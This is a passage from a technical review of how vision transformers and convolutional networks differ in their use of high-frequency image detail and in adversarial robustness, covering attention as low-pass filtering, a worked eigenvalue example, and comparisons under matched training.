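| 10th | 21.8 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| 25th | 30.2 | 14.8 | 7.0 |
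| 50th | 40.4 | 16.4 | 7.6 |

At the median, ViT-L has a fivefold advantage over ResNet-50, but BiT, also a convolutional network, closes 24 of the 33 points between them. BiT and ViT-L were both pretrained on ImageNet-22K before training on ImageNet, whereas ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet alone, so much of the advantage may come from pretraining rather than from the transformer architecture.

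Much of the remaining difference in error rate between BiT and ViT-L is constant across waves. From the 10th percentile to the 90th, the error rate rises by 37.1 points for ResNet-50, 9.1 for BiT and 6.4 for ViT-L. By this measure, which excludes errors that a model makes regardless of the wave, BiT closes 91% of the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-L.

These numbers probably aren't ordinary error rates. ViT-L misclassifies about 15% of clean ImageNet images, yet for half of the waves its reported error rate is 7.6% or less. Paul and Chen may have counted how often a wave changed the model's prediction, or counted an answer as wrong only if the right label was not among the model's top five. The comparison between models may still be valid, but the absolute values are hard to interpret.

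Paul and Chen credit larger pretraining datasets and wider networks for BiT's and ViT's low sensitivity. BiT has 388 million parameters, ViT-L has 305 million and ResNet-50 has 26 million. BiT also replaces batch normalisation, which Wang and colleagues found increases the use of high frequencies. Any of these differences could have helped, and the experiment does not separate their effects. In the heat map, ResNet-50 was worst towards the higher frequencies.

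In another experiment, they used the DeepFool attack to find very small perturbations for ResNet-50, a smaller BiT and ViT-B. The perturbations for the two convolutional networks were concentrated at low frequencies, while those for ViT-B covered almost the whole spectrum. If a perturbation's spectrum shows where a model is sensitive, ViT-B had a larger share of its sensitivity at high frequencies than the convolutional networks did, which is the opposite of what the band-restricted attacks suggest. Both findings can be true, because a ViT could be less sensitive than a ResNet in every band and still have its sensitivity spread more evenly across the bands.

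### What does neglecting fine detail cost?

If plain ViTs make poor use of high frequencies, they may be missing clues that would help them with ordinary photographs. Bai and colleagues tried to recover those clues with a training method called HAT. It adds small adversarial perturbations to the training images and trains the network on both the clean and the perturbed versions. For an image x, the quantity to minimise is

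L(x) + α·L(x + δ) + β·K(x + δ, x)

L is the usual classification loss, and K measures how much the model's predictions differ between the perturbed and clean images. The perturbation δ is chosen to maximize the last two terms without changing any pixel by more than 2/255. For ViT-B, α was 3 and β was 0.01. These perturbations have much more of their energy at high frequencies than natural images do, so the network trains on many versions of each photograph that differ in fine detail but have the same label. The last 100 of the 300 passes through the training data use only clean images.

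HAT raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet from 82.0% to 83.2%. Using only high-frequency perturbations gave 83.0%, and using only low-frequency ones gave 81.9%. Ordinary training, extended to use as much computation as HAT, reached at most 82.5%. The gain thus depends on the frequency of the perturbations, not just on extra training.

However, the experiment tested only the two ends of the spectrum. By the paper's definition of filter size, the low-frequency perturbations stayed within about 5 cycles per image and the high-frequency ones were above about 107. Perturbations in between might have helped as much or more.

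Training with high-frequency perturbations (HAT) made ViT-B more accurate on high-pass images. A heat map showed that ordinary ViT-B was very sensitive to high-frequency noise and that HAT reduced this sensitivity. A plausible explanation for both changes is that the network learned to use fine details that a small perturbation can't erase.

ViT-B's gain of 1.2 points from HAT is a rough estimate of how much it loses by neglecting fine detail, and is probably too high. ResNet-50, which supposedly already uses fine detail well, gained 0.4 points, so some of the benefit seems to come from training on perturbed images in general. If that general benefit is the same for both networks, about 0.8 points of ViT-B's gain come from better use of fine detail. Even this estimate is uncertain. Swin-T's design should already help it with fine detail, so it should have gained less than the plain ViT-S,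 but both gained 0.8 points.

Vision transformers' weakness at high frequencies may do more harm when data are scarce. ViT-B gained 7.1 points from HAT when trained on only an eighth of ImageNet. Bai and colleagues suggest that a small dataset makes the weakness worse. But a small dataset also makes overfitting worse, which training on perturbed images could reduce regardless of which frequencies the network uses.

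### Newer evidence

A more recent comparison, *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), supports a difference between the architectures, though on small images. Chen, Yang and colleagues attacked models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, then low-pass filtered the attacked images. On CIFAR-10 they used four convolutional networks and three transformers: ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B (a plain ViT that its designers trained without a larger dataset).

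When the filter passed only low frequencies, the convolutional networks classified attacked and clean images about equally well. As it let in higher frequencies, their accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. The transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks and through low and middle frequencies in transformers.

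These results are hard to compare with the ImageNet results because the images differ in size. A ViT-B/16 would cut a 32-pixel CIFAR image into only four patches, so the transformers presumably received enlarged copies. Enlarging an image moves all of its original content into the lowest part of the spectrum, so an attack on that content will look low-frequency. The grouping also differs from that of Bai and colleagues, because Swin behaves like the plain ViT here.

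Studies of current pretrained models have tended to test only transformers. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that between 89% and 95% of the energy of adversarial gradients lies in the middle and high bands for four CLIP ViTs. An even spread of energy across the frequencies of a 224-pixel image would also put 94% of it above 32 cycles per image, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the idea that ViTs are insensitive to high frequencies. Without a convolutional CLIP model measured in the same way, it isn't possible to tell from these percentages which architecture is more sensitive.

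Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested what frequency information ViTs retain. They divided the spectrum into 12 bands and trained linear probes to predict how much of an image's power lies in each band. In two CLIP models and DINOv2, predictions were best from the middle layers and worse from the final output, but the output still gave better predictions in every band than the average of the first-layer tokens. These models therefore retain some information about the amount of fine detail through to their output. They could still have poor accuracy on high-pass images, because recognising what an image depicts is much harder than estimating how much fine detail it contains.

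### What the comparisons leave confounded

Training can change a ViT's robustness by more than the difference between a ViT and a ResNet. Shao, Shi and colleagues tested three models with the ViT-B/16 architecture. Under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.001, DeiT-B kept 20.4% accuracy, the version pretrained on ImageNet-22K kept 39.8%, and a version trained on ImageNet alone with sharpness-aware minimisation kept 59.8%. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The ResNet kept 13.2%, and a ResNet-50 with simple channel attention kept 21.6%, slightly more than DeiT-B. These attacks covered all frequencies, so the results don't show how much of the variation in robustness was in the high band.

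*FastDINOv2* (2025) introduces a training schedule for DINOv2 that begins with coarse image content. The new schedule changed the model's heat map, with errors falling substantially at low-to-middle frequencies but rising in part of the middle-to-high range. Both versions are vision transformers, so two models' heat maps can differ for reasons other than architecture.

The amount of pretraining data does not fully explain the differences either. Shao, Shi and colleagues included a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million hashtagged photographs, and it scored 12.4% under the high-frequency attack in the table, less than the 17.1% of the ResNet trained on ImageNet alone. BiT's good heat map may therefore come more from its width or normalisation than from its data. Alternatively, more data may make a network less sensitive to a fixed wave without protecting it from a perturbation designed to fool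 it.

Benz and colleagues included ViTs trained only on ImageNet. An attack limited to 0.3/255 fooled ResNet-50 on 86% of the images, the base ViT on 68% and the large ViT on 77%. But when they used an optimisation-based attack to measure the smallest total change needed to fool each model, a smaller change fooled the large ViT (0.335) than ResNet-50 (0.371). With equal training data, the ViTs' advantage was smaller and depended on the attack. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

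The robustness gap may also have causes unrelated to frequency. Benz and colleagues trained three small networks of about equal size to distinguish a single vertical stripe from a single horizontal one. Fooling the convolutional network took a perturbation of size 12.6, compared with 25.1 for a fully connected network and 27.8 for a ViT. A convolutional network responds to a stripe wherever it appears, so the attack could combine the effects of faint stripes all over the image. The fully connected network was nearly as robust as the ViT despite having no self-attention. If the same thing happens in photographs, some of the ResNets' weakness under attack comes from applying the same filters at every position, and researchers comparing attacks would wrongly attribute it to a preference for high frequencies.

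Measuring accuracy on filtered images avoids that problem, so the comparison by Bai and colleagues is the best evidence of the five that architecture matters. But the models they compared differ in size, and distillation improved ViT-B's use of high frequencies without changing its architecture. Isolating the effect of architecture would require convolutional networks and ViTs of similar size, trained on the same data with the same recipe.

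## Does self-attention explain the difference?

The usual explanation for the plain ViT's weak use of fine detail is that self-attention averages tokens, which blurs them. Bai and colleagues suggested this explanation for their own results, proposing that stacked attention layers may act like repeated low-pass filters and stacked convolutions like repeated high-pass filters. The evidence is a set of measurements inside trained networks and a theorem about softmax. Both concern internal feature maps, which have a much coarser grid than the image, so neither applies directly to the frequencies of the image.

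### Attention as averaging

Self-attention computes weighted averages, and the softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) describe this averaging as a trainable blur whose weights depend on the image.

Park and Kim measured the blur using feature maps. Tokens lie on a grid, so the values of the same entry in every token's vector, say the 50th, form a small picture called a feature map, which has its own Fourier transform. After each layer, they compared the strength of the map's highest frequency with that of zero frequency, which is the map's average. In a ViT on ImageNet, attention layers almost always weakened the high frequencies, while the feed-forward layers, the small networks that process each token separately, strengthened them. In the early layers, however, attention strengthened them too. Attention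 also generally weakened high frequencies in Swin and in PiT, another transformer with feature maps at several scales. In a ResNet, the convolutions strengthened them.

Attention also tended to reduce the variance between positions in a feature map, while convolutions and feed-forward layers increased it. The variance still tended to grow with depth, so the other layers added more than attention's averaging removed.

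Park and Kim also added random noise to images in one frequency band at a time. Each band covered a tenth of the range, or about 11 cycles per image at 224 pixels. The ViT was vulnerable to low-frequency noise and the ResNet to high-frequency noise. They inferred that attention draws on low-frequency signals and convolution on high-frequency ones.

This experiment measures sensitivity, though, so it doesn't show which parts of the image the networks rely on. The published formula also filters the noise without rescaling it, so if the bands are rings, the outermost has 19 times as much noise power as the innermost. That would make both networks look weaker at high frequencies than they are, but comparing them within one band would still be fair.

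The "highest frequency" in the layer measurements also depends on the size of the feature map. ResNet-50's maps shrink from 56 positions across to 7 as the network gets deeper, so their highest frequency falls from 28 cycles per image to 3.5. In the last layers, a convolution that strengthens "high frequencies" therefore strengthens differences between large regions of the image.

### The low-pass theorem

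Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved that every softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter in a particular sense. Let z be a feature map written as a list of n numbers, one per token, and let A be the n-by-n matrix of attention weights. We can split any such list into its mean and its deviations from the mean. A matrix is low-pass by their definition if applying it again and again makes the deviations vanish relative to the mean:

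size of the deviations of Aᵗz / size of the mean of Aᵗz → 0 as t → ∞

The proof uses two properties of A: all its entries are positive, and each row adds up to 1. Because the rows add up to 1, A leaves a constant map unchanged, so the constant map is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a classical result about positive matrices, implies that every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Repeated multiplication by A therefore shrinks every other component towards zero, and all tokens approach the same value. (The ratio is not informative in the special case where that value is zero.)

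Self-attention makes each new value a weighted average of all the old ones, with every weight above zero. Unless the old values are all equal, the largest new value is below the largest old one and the smallest new value is above the smallest old one, so the range shrinks at every step. Real networks compute new attention weights in each layer, but the product of these attention matrices also has positive entries and rows that add up to 1, so the theorem applies to it too.

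This definition of "low-pass" is weaker than the ordinary one because it counts everything except the mean as high-frequency, even a gradual change from one side of the photograph to the other. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) also treats the map with its mean subtracted as the high-pass version.

The theorem also describes only the limit, and a single attention layer can make a pattern finer. Suppose four tokens in a row have the values 1, 1, 0, 0. The first and third tokens put nearly all their attention weight on the first token, and the second and fourth put nearly all theirs on the third. The new values are then about 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the finest pattern possible with four tokens. Applying the same weights again makes all four values about 1, as the theorem requires. The theorem is therefore compatible with attention strengthening high frequencies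 in the early layers where it did so.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also derived a limit on how much of the deviations can survive one layer. If no attention score (the input to the softmax) exceeds α in absolute value, the layer multiplies the size of the deviations by at most

‖W‖ · √( n·e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1) )

where ‖W‖ is the most by which the layer's value weights, a linear map applied to each token's content, can stretch a vector. The square root is 1 when all scores are zero and approaches √n when they are large. A ViT with 196 patches has √n = 14, so the bound guarantees shrinkage for all possible scores only if ‖W‖ is below 1/14. With larger value weights, the deviations may shrink or grow.

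One of their methods for undoing the smoothing, AttnScale, splits each attention matrix into plain averaging and a remainder, then amplifies the remainder by a learned amount. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of DeiT-S, a small plain ViT, from 79.8% to 80.7%, and that of Swin-S from 83.0% to 83.4%. These gains suggest that smoothing does some harm. But the test used ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show whether the networks recovered fine detail or differences between large regions.

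### A worked example

Real transformer layers contain more than an attention matrix. A skip connection adds the layer's input to its output, and Park and Kim note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a whole attention block is low-pass. A simple matrix makes the effect of the skip connection easy to calculate:

A = (1 − a)I + (a/n)11ᵀ

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves the tokens unchanged, and (1/n)11ᵀ replaces every token with the mean of all tokens. With a = 0.5, each token becomes half its own value plus half the mean. The combined matrix has only positive entries and each row adds up to 1, so a softmax can produce it.

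The token values are z = m + d, where m is their mean and d their deviations from it. Averaging preserves the mean, but the deviations sum to zero, so they remain only in the half that each token keeps. This gives Az = m + 0.5d. A skip connection adds the original values, giving z + Az = 2m + 1.5d. Relative to the mean, the deviations are now 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as large as before.

The value weights can reverse this result. In this example they are a single number, w, which multiplies the output of attention before the skip connection adds the input. With w = −1, the layer computes z − Az = 0.5d. Only the deviations remain, so the layer sharpens the map even though its attention matrix has not changed. The table shows two tokens that start at 3 and 1.

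| Layer | New values | Mean | Deviations | Deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting values) | 3, 1 | 2 | ±1 | 0.5 |
| Attention alone | 2.5, 1.5 | 2 | ±0.5 | 0.25 |
| Attention with skip connection | 5.5, 2.5 | 4 | ±1.5 | 0.375 |
| The same, with w = −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | ±0.5 | undefined (the mean is zero) |

Over ViT-B's 12 layers, attention alone would reduce the ratio of deviation to mean to 0.02% of its starting value. With a skip connection and w = 1, the ratio would fall to 3% of its starting value, but the deviations themselves would grow by a factor of about 130. They would be small only relative to the mean, which a later layer could subtract.

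With a value weight of w, the layer with a skip connection multiplies the mean by 1 + w and the deviations by 1 + 0.5w. Any positive w smooths the map. A w between −4/3 and 0 sharpens it, and a w below −4/3 smooths it again, because the mean's multiplier is then negative and larger in magnitude than the deviations' multiplier.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues proved that a skip connection raises the limit on the deviations' growth above 1, so the limit no longer forces the deviations to vanish. A feed-forward layer multiplies the limit by another constant. They still called it "inevitable that high-frequency components are continuously diluted", arguing that skip connections and feed-forward layers amplify low and high frequencies equally.

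That conclusion doesn't follow from an upper limit, and a feed-forward layer can treat the mean and the deviations from it differently. If two tokens have the values 11 and 9, a feed-forward layer that subtracts 10 from each removes the mean and leaves the deviations unchanged. Park and Kim's measurements also show feed-forward layers strengthening high frequencies relative to the mean.

### Are trained transformers low-pass?

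In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) generalised the calculation in the example. They studied a network that repeats one attention layer with a skip connection. Each layer multiplies a pattern of token values by 1 + λ_H·λ_A, where λ_A is the corresponding eigenvalue of the attention matrix and λ_H is the corresponding eigenvalue of the value and projection weights taken together. After many layers, the pattern with the largest multiplier dominates.

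In the worked example, λ_A is 1 for the mean and 0.5 for the deviations, and λ_H is w. Dovonon and colleagues proved that if every λ_H is positive, the mean dominates and all tokens become alike. If every λ_H lies between −1 and 0, some other pattern dominates and the tokens stay different. Without the skip connection, the tokens always become alike, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues proved. So whether a transformer acts as a low-pass filter depends on the weights it has learned.

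Their measurements, however, show that many trained vision transformers do smooth their tokens. Tokens became more alike with depth in ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and DeiT3-L, all trained for ImageNet, but less alike in ViT-Ti, a very small model trained on CIFAR-100. The next table shows how much each type of layer changed the ratio of deviations to mean. Layer normalisation, in the last column, rescales each token's vector.

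| Model | Attention | Feed-forward | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | −0.165 | +0.425 | −0.073 |
| ViT-S | −0.123 | +0.175 | −0.126 |
| ViT-B | −0.535 | +0.061 | +0.157 |
| ViT-L | +0.008 | +0.624 | −0.364 |
| DeiT-B | −0.961 | +0.258 | +0.338 |
| DeiT3-L | −1.012 | −0.604 | +0.811 |

Attention lowered the ratio in five of the six models, and feed-forward layers raised it in five. This agrees with Park and Kim's account of the individual layers.

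The eigenvalue theory predicts the behaviour of full-sized models less well. Dovonon and colleagues found that the eigenvalues λ_H in trained vision models are mostly negative, which should favour sharpening. They also trained models with eigenvalues restricted to produce either sharpening or smoothing. On CIFAR-100, attention changed the ratio by +0.418 in the sharpening model and −0.121 in the smoothing model, as predicted. On ImageNet, the changes were −0.048 and +0.043, which are small and opposite to the prediction. They suggest that negative weights in layer normalisation could explain such mismatches, because these weights can reverse the effect of the attention layer that follows. Their proofs do not cover layer normalisation or feed-forward layers.

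Other researchers have deliberately built sharpening into attention. Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, replace the attention matrix A with a weighted sum of I, A and a higher power of A, and learn the weights during training. The sum can smooth or sharpen, depending on the signs and sizes of the weights. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) subtracts the attention filter from a filter that passes all frequencies, then mixes the resulting high-pass filter with the original. In the worked example, the subtraction gives I − A, the layer with w = −1.

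### From the token grid to the image

Even if attention always smoothed, it would smooth differences between tokens, and most fine detail lies inside a single patch. A 224-pixel image split into 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. Fourteen samples can represent at most 7 cycles, so the highest frequency on the token grid is 7 cycles per image in each direction, which corresponds to coarse layout. The band that people use most, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, is entirely above that limit.

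Finer detail enters through the patch embedding, the linear map that turns each patch into a token. A 16-by-16-pixel patch in three colours has 768 values, and ViT-B's tokens have 768 entries, so the map can in principle keep every pixel. Fine stripes inside a patch then change its token, and attention can pass this information on.

A wave's frequency on the token grid can be quite different from its frequency in the image. For example, vertical stripes at 56 cycles per image fit exactly four cycles into each patch, so every patch gives the same token, apart from the position code. On the token grid, this fine texture has zero frequency, so averaging the tokens leaves it unchanged.

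Stripes at 60 cycles per image shift slightly from one patch to the next. These shifts add up to four cycles across the image, so the stripes look like a 4-cycle wave on the patch grid. A wave's frequency on the grid is the difference between its frequency in the image and the nearest multiple of 14, the number of patches per side. If attention removed everything but the mean of each first-layer feature map, it would erase a wave at 3 cycles per image but keep one at 56, which is a multiple of 14 and therefore constant across the grid.

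Aliasing makes fine patterns appear as coarse ones. *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer* (2021) attributes aliasing in ViTs to cutting images into separate patches. *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing* (2024) notes that overlapping or smaller patches, which sample the image more densely, improve performance.

The patch grid also allows another interpretation of Park and Kim's noise test. Nine of their ten noise bands lie above 11 cycles per image, which is too high for the token grid to represent directly. Fine random noise gives each token a nearly independent error, and averaging cancels independent errors. Averaging all 196 tokens equally would reduce these errors by a factor of 14. Coarse noise shifts neighbouring tokens together, so averaging them cancels much less of it. A repeated texture such as fur can affect many tokens in a similar way and remain after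 averaging. A ViT could therefore resist fine noise and still depend on fine texture.

### What survives inside the network

*ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fine detail gets past the patch embedding in the image encoder of Qwen3.8, a model that answers questions about pictures. The encoder cuts images into 16-pixel patches, processes them with transformer layers and then merges each 2-by-2 block of tokens into one. The researchers trained linear decoders to reconstruct 32-by-32-pixel regions from the features at each stage, and defined the cut-off as the frequency at which the decoder explained only half of the variance.

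On the scale of a 224-pixel image, the patch embedding kept detail up to the limit of 112 cycles per image. The merging step had a cut-off of about 60 cycles without the transformer layers, while the full encoder had a cut-off of about 5. The transformer layers therefore make the exact pixels much harder to recover, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward layers.

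A network can lose the exact pixels but keep the information that fine detail carries. Zhan and colleagues also swapped the light and dark stripes in a fine pattern at 14 cycles per image. This changed the patch embedding greatly (a cosine distance of 1.42, where 2 is the maximum) and the final token very little (0.07). A network that detects fine stripes in a region without recording where each stripe falls would give the same result, and could still use the stripes to recognise a tabby cat.

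A further test used a strip covered by ten of the merged tokens and containing up to 20 small shapes. At 20 shapes, there are about two per token, well above the encoder's cut-off, yet a linear classifier identified the number of shapes from the final tokens with 100% accuracy. This may be partly because overall brightness changes with the number of shapes.

Kitessa and Zhao used linear probes to predict the power in each frequency band, and their results also suggest that attention does not filter out the image's high frequencies. Averaged over the bands, the correlation between predicted and true power rose from 0.26–0.42 after the patch embedding to 0.71–0.76 in the middle layers. Over the remaining transformer layers it fell by 17 to 27%, about equally in all bands, whereas filtering should have reduced it most in the highest bands. In DINOv2's final step, from the average of the patch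 tokens to a single summary token, the correlation fell more in the four lowest bands (about 19%) than in the four highest (about 12%).

Kitessa and Zhao interpret the low starting correlations as a sign that the patch embedding is a low-pass filter, which conflicts with what Zhan and colleagues found. The conflict probably arises because Kitessa and Zhao averaged all the first-layer tokens. Because the embedding is linear, this mean depends only on the average patch. Fine patterns that are positioned differently in different patches cancel out in that average, even if each token preserves them perfectly.

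### Convolutions can smooth or sharpen

The other half of the explanation, that convolutions are high-pass filters, is not a property of convolution either. Consider two filters with three weights each, applied to a row of pixels:

smoothing: (¼, ½, ¼)  sharpening: (−1, 3, −1)

Both filters leave a constant row unchanged because their weights add up to 1. On the finest possible pattern, 1, −1, 1, −1, the first filter gives ¼·(−1) + ½·1 + ¼·(−1) = 0 and erases it. The second gives (−1)·(−1) + 3·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 5 and makes it five times as strong. The ResNets that Park and Kim measured learned their tendency to amplify from their data and training.

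Softmax attention can't produce the sharpening filter with a single set of weights, since none of them can be negative. But a transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own attention matrix and value weights, and adds up their outputs. One head could put nearly all its weight on each token's left neighbour and multiply the result by −1. A second could do the same with the right neighbour, and a third could keep the token itself and multiply it by 3. Adding these outputs applies the sharpening filter to the tokens. Park and Kim acknowledge that attention is at least as expressive as convolution, though training may not lead it to behave that way.

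Comparisons between transformers also suggest that softmax is not the main cause of the plain ViT's weakness on high-pass images. ConViT, Swin and Twins all do better on these images, although they also use softmax attention, and in Swin it still generally weakens the high frequencies of the feature maps. But Swin starts from 4-pixel patches, whose grid can represent up to 28 cycles per image, and ConViT has convolution-like attention layers. Patch size and the way attention treats neighbouring tokens are therefore more plausible architectural causes than softmax.

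## Does the difference survive when training is matched?

A convolutional network can become as robust as a plain ViT with matched training and some design changes. It is less clear whether it also relies on high frequencies as little as a ViT does, because most matched comparisons measured robustness but not frequency reliance.

### Why the early comparisons were unequal

Early studies often compared ViT-B with ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many parameters. As Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, the networks also differed in their training images, number of training epochs and augmentations. Any of these differences could affect robustness.

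Using one recipe for both networks can also be unfair, because designers tune recipes for a particular architecture. When Bai, Mei and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AdamW, the optimiser normally used for transformers, its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.4%. Shao, Shi and colleagues therefore kept each model as its designers had tuned it, as did Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*.

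Model size is also hard to match, because models with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of computation. Pinto and colleagues note that ViT-L has about 305 million parameters with either 16- or 32-pixel patches, but needs about four times as much computation with 16-pixel patches.

### DeiT-S against ResNet-50

Bai, Mei and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which is about the same size at 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes, and accuracy was 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

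Under AutoAttack with a limit of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. This 4-point gap is much smaller than the 27-point gap between ViT-B and the ResNet in the earlier study by Shao, Shi and colleagues. Bai, Mei and colleagues then trained both networks on attacked images and tested them with a limit of 4/255. DeiT-S kept 35.5% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 26.4%. But ResNet-50 also kept 35.5% when they replaced its ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use.

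They also tested the networks on three out-of-distribution image sets. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that are difficult for classifiers, and ImageNet-C contains photographs damaged by blur, noise, fog, JPEG compression and other corruptions. Stylized-ImageNet keeps the shapes of objects but replaces their textures. The scores are percentages, except on ImageNet-C, where the score is an error measure, so lower is better.

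| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

The best training recipe closed between a third and nearly three-fifths of each gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. Training ResNet-50 on DeiT-S's outputs did not close the rest. A hybrid that fed a small ResNet's features into transformer layers did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet, but worse than DeiT-S. Bai, Mei and colleagues concluded that the remaining advantage comes from "self-attention-like architectures".

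However, the size of the advantage depends on which models are compared. After 300 passes, DeiT-S (79.9% on ImageNet) still beat ResNet-101 (80.2%), which has twice as many parameters, on all three sets, but by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A may also favour transformers, because its creators chose photographs that had fooled a ResNet-50.

The conclusion about self-attention is also too specific. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differ in how they divide the image, the distance across which they can combine information, and how many normalisation and activation layers they have. Comparing whole networks can show that architecture matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

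### The changes that let convolutional networks catch up

A year later, two of the same researchers and two others tested these parts separately. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, trained convolutional networks with the standard 300-pass DeiT recipe and kept their computation close to that of DeiT-S. They started from ResNet variants with depth-wise convolutions, which filter each feature map separately, and made three changes:

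- They replaced the ResNet's first layers with a linear map of separate 16-by-16-pixel patches, as in a ViT.
- They enlarged the filters from 3 by 3 positions to as many as 11 by 11.
- They kept only one normalisation layer and one activation layer in each block, instead of three of each.

The table shows results for one of their four variants. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

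| Model | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Depth-wise ResNet | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
| With 16-pixel patches | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 32.0 |
| With all three changes | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |

With all three changes, the convolutional network beat DeiT-S on all four robustness sets without any self-attention, as did the other three variants. Self-attention is therefore not necessary for this kind of robustness, though it may still be one way to achieve it.

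In this variant, the patches alone produced 80% of the gain on Stylized-ImageNet and 74% of the gain on ImageNet-C. Patches of 8 pixels worked better than patches of 4 pixels, with higher accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet (12.7% versus 11.4%) and lower error on ImageNet-C (47.6 versus 51.2). With 4-pixel patches, the ImageNet-C error was slightly worse than before.

Another experiment helps separate the effect of the coarse grid from that of the patches. Wang, Bai and colleagues replaced the patches with four small overlapping convolutions that also shrink the image 16-fold. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet was 16.2%, nearly as high as with patches, but the ImageNet-C error fell only to 48.4. The coarse grid seems to account for most of the improvement on images with altered textures, while the separate patches also help with corruptions.

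### Patch size in vision transformers

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found a similar effect of patch size in ViTs. On the cue-conflict images, they measured shape accuracy, the share of all images that a model classified by shape. ViTs with 32-pixel patches scored higher than those with 16-pixel patches, although the 16-pixel models did better on ordinary photographs, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

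They suggest that larger patches may preserve more of an object's shape. But, as with shape bias, a higher score may only mean that the models recognise textures less well. Larger patches can also make models less robust. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues searched for the shifts and rotations that did the most harm, models with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets, while those with 16-pixel patches did about as well as ResNets.

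Changing a network's architecture can affect how much it uses texture even if its learned filters stay the same. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, froze the filters of a convolutional network, spaced out the positions that its pooling layers compare and retrained only the final classifier. Accuracy on dog breeds fell from 71.5% to 58.7%, while accuracy on traffic signs rose from 84.7% to 86.4%. They interpret this as a shift towards shape, but accuracy on sketches also fell slightly, so the network may mainly have lost information about texture.

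Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that ViTs were less robust to corruptions than ResNets of similar size with pretraining on ImageNet alone, but more robust to most corruptions with pretraining on the much larger JFT-300M. However, DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 after training on ImageNet alone, so a ViT can be robust without a larger dataset if its training recipe suits it.

### ConvNeXt against transformers

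Pinto and colleagues compared ViT and Swin with BiT and ConvNeXt, whose designers borrowed several features from transformers. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-22K.

In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. After fine-tuning, Pinto and colleagues tested the models with one half randomized. Every model kept at least 95.7% accuracy when the photograph was random, but accuracy fell to between 48% and 53%, about chance, when the digit was random. Both kinds of network had learned to use the digit, the easier clue, and almost ignored the photograph.

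On the cue-conflict images, ConvNeXt-B gave the correct shape for 30.6%, ViT-B for 30.8% and Swin-B for 27.0%. ViT-L did much better than ConvNeXt-L, with 47.2% against 35.2%. But ConvNeXt depended less on backgrounds. When the replacement background came from another class rather than the same class, accuracy fell by 3.5 points for ConvNeXt-B, 4.3 for ViT-B and 4.5 for Swin-B. Across their experiments, Pinto and colleagues found "no clear winner".

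This result shows that a well-tuned convolutional network can match well-tuned transformers. It doesn't show that the architectures would be equal under one training recipe, because these networks had similar pretraining data but their recipes differed. Data and image size can also matter more than the choice of architecture. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), the paper that introduced ConvNeXt, ConvNeXt-B scored 36.7% on ImageNet-A after training on ImageNet alone, and 62.3% with ImageNet-22K pretraining and larger input images.

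### Which studies measured frequency?

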